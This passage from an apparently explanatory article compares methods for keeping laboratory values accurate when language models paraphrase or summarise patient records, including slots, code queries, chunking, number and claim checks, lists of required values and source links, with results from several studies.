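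A stricter version hides the values from the model. Lehmann and Werthebach (2026), in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, used it to produce artificial German discharge letters for testing software that removes patients' identities. They gave the model only the type of detail each slot would hold, such as a name or a date, and its grammatical form. Of 1,150 letters, 40 (3.5%) had broken slots. Another 91 (7.9%) failed checks for identifying details outside the slots, though seven were false alarms.

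The most common stray detail was the patient's age, usually in letters that had no slot for it. The model evidently tended to include an age, so it made one up. The same could happen with laboratory results if a model tends to mention sodium and the record has none, so a slot that prints "sodium not measured" may help.

When Lehmann and Werthebach removed the slots and had the model write and label the identifying details itself, the share of letters that failed the checks rose from 9% to 21% in a set of 100. That comparison counts unlabeled details, not wrong values, so it doesn't show how much slots would improve the accuracy of laboratory results.

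### Code for trends and counts

Slots protect single values, but the model still has to work out whether creatinine rose or how often potassium was above 5.5. A program can calculate these answers from the table. For example, to find when haemoglobin first fell below 8, the model can write a query that selects the haemoglobin rows, sorts them by time and returns the first result below 8.

EHRMaster, a method from Yang and colleagues, has three stages. The model first writes a plan for answering a question, then matches the terms in the plan to fields in the tables, and finally decides whether to write code or answer directly. For example, to calculate the cost of a hospital stay, it writes a short program that selects the bills between admission and discharge and adds them up. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Best earlier" is the best result from 11 other methods on each task.

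| Type of question | Gemini 2.0 alone | Best earlier | EHRMaster | Gemini 2.5 alone | Best earlier | EHRMaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up information (2 tasks) | 54 | 89 | 99 | 78 | 95 | 100 |
| Aggregating data (3 tasks) | 25 | 80 | 88 | 86 | 88 | 96 |
| Arithmetic (2 tasks) | 61 | 92 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

EHRMaster improved greatly on Gemini 2.0 alone, but did worse than the best earlier methods in arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 needed EHRMaster much less and had a perfect arithmetic score without it. The scores for the models alone come from artificial patients, and Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the EHRMaster scores do too, so the gains are approximate. The gains were measured on answers to questions, and nobody has shown that they carry over to a whole paraphrase.

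Using code helped little on tasks that need medical judgement. On one of the two diagnostic tasks, Gemini 2.5 had an AUROC of 0.587 alone and 0.593 with EHRMaster.

SymGen can also put a calculation inside a slot. The model might write {creatinine day 2 − creatinine day 1}, and the program would print the result. On school mathematics problems with ordinary numbers, GPT-4 solved 95% with or without SymGen. When the problems contained very large numbers, it solved 64% by reasoning in words, 75% with SymGen and 79.5% by writing a complete program.

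Code can also introduce errors, because most programming languages store decimals in binary, where many have no exact form. In Python, 1.4 − 1.1 gives 0.2999999999999998. Doctors use a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL to diagnose acute kidney injury, and a simple check in code for that rise would miss a patient whose creatinine went from 1.1 to 1.4. Rounding the difference before the comparison prevents this.

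The model can also write the wrong query. A query for "creatinine" may return urine results, and a query for the latest value may sort by when the result became available instead of when staff took the sample. The code then runs without error and returns a real number that doesn't belong in the sentence. Hospitals can reduce this risk by having programmers write and test the most common queries, so the model only has to choose among them. Bateni and Abdolali do something similar for two appendicitis scores, which their program calculates only if every component is available.

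### Chunks and instructions

Some methods, such as cutting a long record into chunks, let the model write the numbers but are meant to make the task easier. In the study of rewritten hospital notes, chunking raised one small model's recall from 31% to 79%, but unsupported claims per note rose about fourfold.

The main drawback of chunks is missing context. One chunk may mention "postoperative day 3" while the date of the operation is in another. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a program that checks clinical notes against hospital tables. Before checking the chunks, the program has a model find the key dates in the whole note and convert relative dates into actual ones. The program correctly assessed 77% of the items in the notes with chunks, compared with 69% without them, and its precision was also slightly higher with chunks.

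That test involved checking rather than writing, but a similar approach could work for a paraphrase. Splitting a record by laboratory test instead of by day keeps all the creatinine results together, so the model can describe their trend. But it also separates creatinine from potassium, which a doctor would want to read together. A program could add a short list of the latest abnormal results to every chunk.

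An instruction to keep every value takes almost no effort to add, so it makes sense to include one. How much it helps is uncertain, because neither the Yonsei study nor the menstrual health study ran the simple experiment of giving the same model the same laboratory table with and without the instruction.

Instructing a model to preserve every fact doesn't guarantee that it will. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, used a language model to paraphrase artificial clinical notes, with instructions to preserve every fact, date and relation in time. A model then judged that 139 of 1,000 notes had lost the order of a diagnosis and a treatment. For another 379, it found no passage that clearly gave the order.

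The true loss is hard to estimate from these figures because the judging model may have made mistakes and some of the original notes were already ambiguous. In about half of the notes where one event was supposed to precede the other, both fell on the same day.

### Matching every number against the table

A program can check a finished text by looking for each of its numbers in the record. This is fast and needs little computing power, but a match shows only that the number occurs somewhere in the record. "Haemoglobin is 6.5" would pass because the example record contains an HbA1c of 6.5.

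In the basketball reports, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that a program that linked each number to any field with the same value picked the right field only 35% to 46% of the time. Laboratory values probably repeat less often than basketball scores, but a record with 240 results is likely to contain several potassium values of 4.1. A useful check therefore compares the test, sign, number, unit and date together. It also needs a rule for rounding and a way to read phrases such as "creatinine has doubled".

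A range check is simpler still. Bateni and Abdolali's program rejects extracted values outside set limits, such as a temperature below 35°C or above 42°C, and treats them as missing. This removes absurd values but misses plausible wrong ones, such as a temperature of 37.0 for a child who had 38.9. It may also miss a wrong unit, as in the text that reported a girl's white blood cell count as 7.7 per microlitre. The program accepts counts from 3 to 50 billion per litre, so 7.7 passes if the extracting model returns the number and ignores the unit.

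Range checks can also delete genuine results, such as a child's dangerously low white cell count of 2.1 billion per litre, which is below the limit of 3. Flagging such results for a person to check would be safer.

Asking a model to correct its own draft is less reliable than exact matching. In the heart-record study, 55% of the reports still had at least one mismatch after a model had corrected them against the records.

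### Checking claims against the record

More elaborate systems also check diagnoses, treatments and descriptions. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split a text into claims. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the patient's notes, and the model labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts.

The researchers tested VeriFact on two accounts of each of 100 hospital stays in MIMIC, one written by a doctor and one by a model. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours judging 13,290 statements, with three clinicians judging each statement. For the model-written accounts, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final verdict on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

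High agreement is easier to reach when most statements are true. In one example from Chung and colleagues, the system found support for 27 of 30 claims. If that is typical, a program that approved everything would be correct about 90% of the time. Even the clinicians often disagreed about possible errors. Their average agreement was only 34% on claims from model-written texts that at least one of them considered unsupported, although this figure excludes the claims that everyone accepted.

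Chung and colleagues also report no separate score for VeriFact on numbers. The system compares the text with notes rather than with the laboratory table, so it can't catch a wrong value copied from an earlier note.

Clinical notes often differ from the structured tables. Kwon and colleagues had annotators compare 105 MIMIC notes with the tables, and 2,195 of 8,042 items (27%) were unsupported. In discharge summaries, 42% of items were unsupported. Not all unsupported items are errors, since hospitals don't enter every finding in a table, but the notes aren't a safe substitute for the laboratory's own data.

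Kwon and colleagues' program, EHR-INSPECTOR, does use the tables. A language model finds the items in each chunk of a note, sets aside past events and future plans, and searches the tables with ready-made query tools. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of four models tested, the program found and correctly judged 73% to 80% of the items, depending on the type of note, with a precision of about 72%. Both figures fell by 5 to 9 percentage points under stricter scoring.

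These notes include descriptions such as "improving", which require the program to interpret several measurements. On an older set of notes, used mainly to test whether single values and events match the tables, the program's F1 score was 86.4, about 25 points above the previous method. This is the closest available result to a score for numbers.

The most common mistake for all four models was stopping the search too early. F1 fell from 74.4 to 69.7 when the researchers renamed the tables and columns, so the program depends partly on familiarity with MIMIC and may do somewhat worse at a hospital that uses its own names.

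A third system checks summaries without a language model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) use fixed rules to break a summary and the patient's record into facts, each with a subject, an attribute, a value and a time. Their program pairs each fact in the summary with the most similar one in the record, then applies a set of rules, including ones for negation, time order and numbers. The numerical rule rejects any difference in value or unit.

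The researchers tested the program on 3,786 facts from 104 summaries, with help from two clinicians. Of the facts the program accepted, 89% were supported. It accepted 82% of the supported facts and caught 69% of the unsupported ones. Two clinicians also judged 97 of the 104 summaries clinically consistent with the record, although about a quarter of the facts were unsupported. Perhaps most of the unsupported facts were minor.

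With such error rates, the program would be impractical for checking a text that is nearly all correct. If a paraphrase stated 240 laboratory values and one was wrong, the program would reject about 42 correct values and still have a 31% chance of missing the wrong one. A doctor who had to investigate that many false alarms would soon stop looking at them.

Zeba and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence for the value of the numerical rule. They report that F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.70 without it. The program accepts a fact only if it passes every rule, so removing a rule should never make it reject more facts. Yet the share of supported facts it accepted also fell, from 82% to 66%.

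### Finding omissions with a list of required values

A tool that checks only the claims a text makes can give a perfect score to a text that leaves out nearly everything. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact doesn't address omissions.

A program has to start from the record to find omissions. Zeba and colleagues' system does this with a rule that looks for important diagnoses, treatments and events missing from the summary, but they don't report how many omissions it found.

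For laboratory results, a list of required values is more direct. For a paraphrase, the list is simply the whole table. For a summary, clinicians can set rules in advance, such as these:

- Include the latest result of every test that is outside its reference range.
- If a result has changed by more than a set amount, include the earlier result too.

With typical adult ranges, these rules would require five of the six results in the example record, all but the troponin. The program then removes from the list every value that the text gives correctly. For the night-shift summary with a creatinine of 1.6 and a potassium of 5.9, it would report the earlier creatinine, the haemoglobin and the HbA1c as missing. It could then ask the model to add them or add them itself in template sentences.

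The list's usefulness depends on its rules, and different readers need different lists. The rules above also omit the troponin because it is normal, although a doctor considering heart damage would want to know it. A list can include normal results that rule out a serious condition, but someone has to think of them beforehand.

The program can check slots by comparing the names in the text with the list. With free text, it must first extract the values, and an extraction error can look like an omission.

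### Links to the source

Hospitals can also leave the checking to readers and make it easier for them. SymGen's slots link each number to the field it came from, so the program can show the source when the reader points at the number.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people recruited online to judge whether basketball reports matched the statistics. Some reports contained one wrong number, which was off by at most two. With source links, people decided 20% faster on average and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding errors. More confidence without more accuracy would be worrying in a hospital, although clinicians checking laboratory values might behave differently.

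A link a program creates from a slot is more trustworthy than a source a model cites in free text. In Andrew's experiment with artificial notes, a model had to quote the passage that supported its answer. The quotations covered 85% of the correct passages on average, and 86% of the quoted text was relevant. These figures may be too high, because the same model helped identify the correct passages.

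A genuine quotation doesn't prove a claim either. Andrew also removed the information about the order of events from some notes, without leaving any sign of the change. The system accepted an answer only if it included an exact quotation from the note, but the model still gave answers that met this requirement for 28% of these notes.

Links don't reveal omissions, because a missing value has nothing to link to. Showing the source table beside the text reveals them, at least for a short record. With 240 results, readers are unlikely to compare every row, but a program could highlight abnormal results that the text doesn't use. A further improvement would be to store each refusal to answer along with the reason, as Andrew's system does, so that a reader can tell a value the system withheld from one that was never in the record.

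### Choosing a method

The methods differ in who does the work and which errors remain. The table's cost and readability ratings are rough judgements, because no study has compared all the methods on the same records.

| Method | Cost | Readability | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Much work to set up, almost none to run | Stiff, and long for large records | A faulty rule that affects every patient |
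| Slots | Some programming and occasional repeat attempts | Close to ordinary prose | A wrong slot or misleading wording |
| Queries and code | Database access and often several model calls | Good for short statements | The wrong field, time or rule |
| Chunks and instructions | Little for instructions, one model call per chunk | Good, but chunks can be repetitive | Any kind of wrong or missing value |
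| Checks afterwards | Low for exact matching, high for claim checking | Unchanged | False alarms and missed errors |
| Source links or table | Some design work and the reader's time | Slightly more cluttered | Readers who don't check, and omissions |

For clinicians, hospitals can sensibly combine slots for the values, tested queries for trends, a list of required values and links to the source table. This keeps the digits unchanged and shows when a required value is missing, so the doctor can concentrate on whether the wording is right.

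In summaries for patients, template slots can hold the few values worth mentioning, with explanations that clinicians have approved in advance. A program rather than the language model should choose between "high" and "normal", because few patients could spot a wrong label. Links to the laboratory table would help only some patients.

If a prediction model accepts numbers, the safest approach is to supply them directly. If it needs text, a template is a good default, because the text doesn't have to be pleasant to read and templates led to better predictions than descriptions written by language models in the TabLLM experiments. When a summary helps a predictor work at another hospital, developers can keep the original values alongside it.

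Developers who produce training text can use slots and discard any text that fails an exact check, since they can always generate more. Lehmann and Werthebach discarded 11% of their letters this way. But it is better to repair failed texts, because discarding removes a larger share of long records than of short ones. If each value has a 99.5% chance of passing, 94% of texts with 12 values will pass, compared with 30% of texts with 240. The remaining collection would contain too few of the sickest patients, who tend to have the most results.
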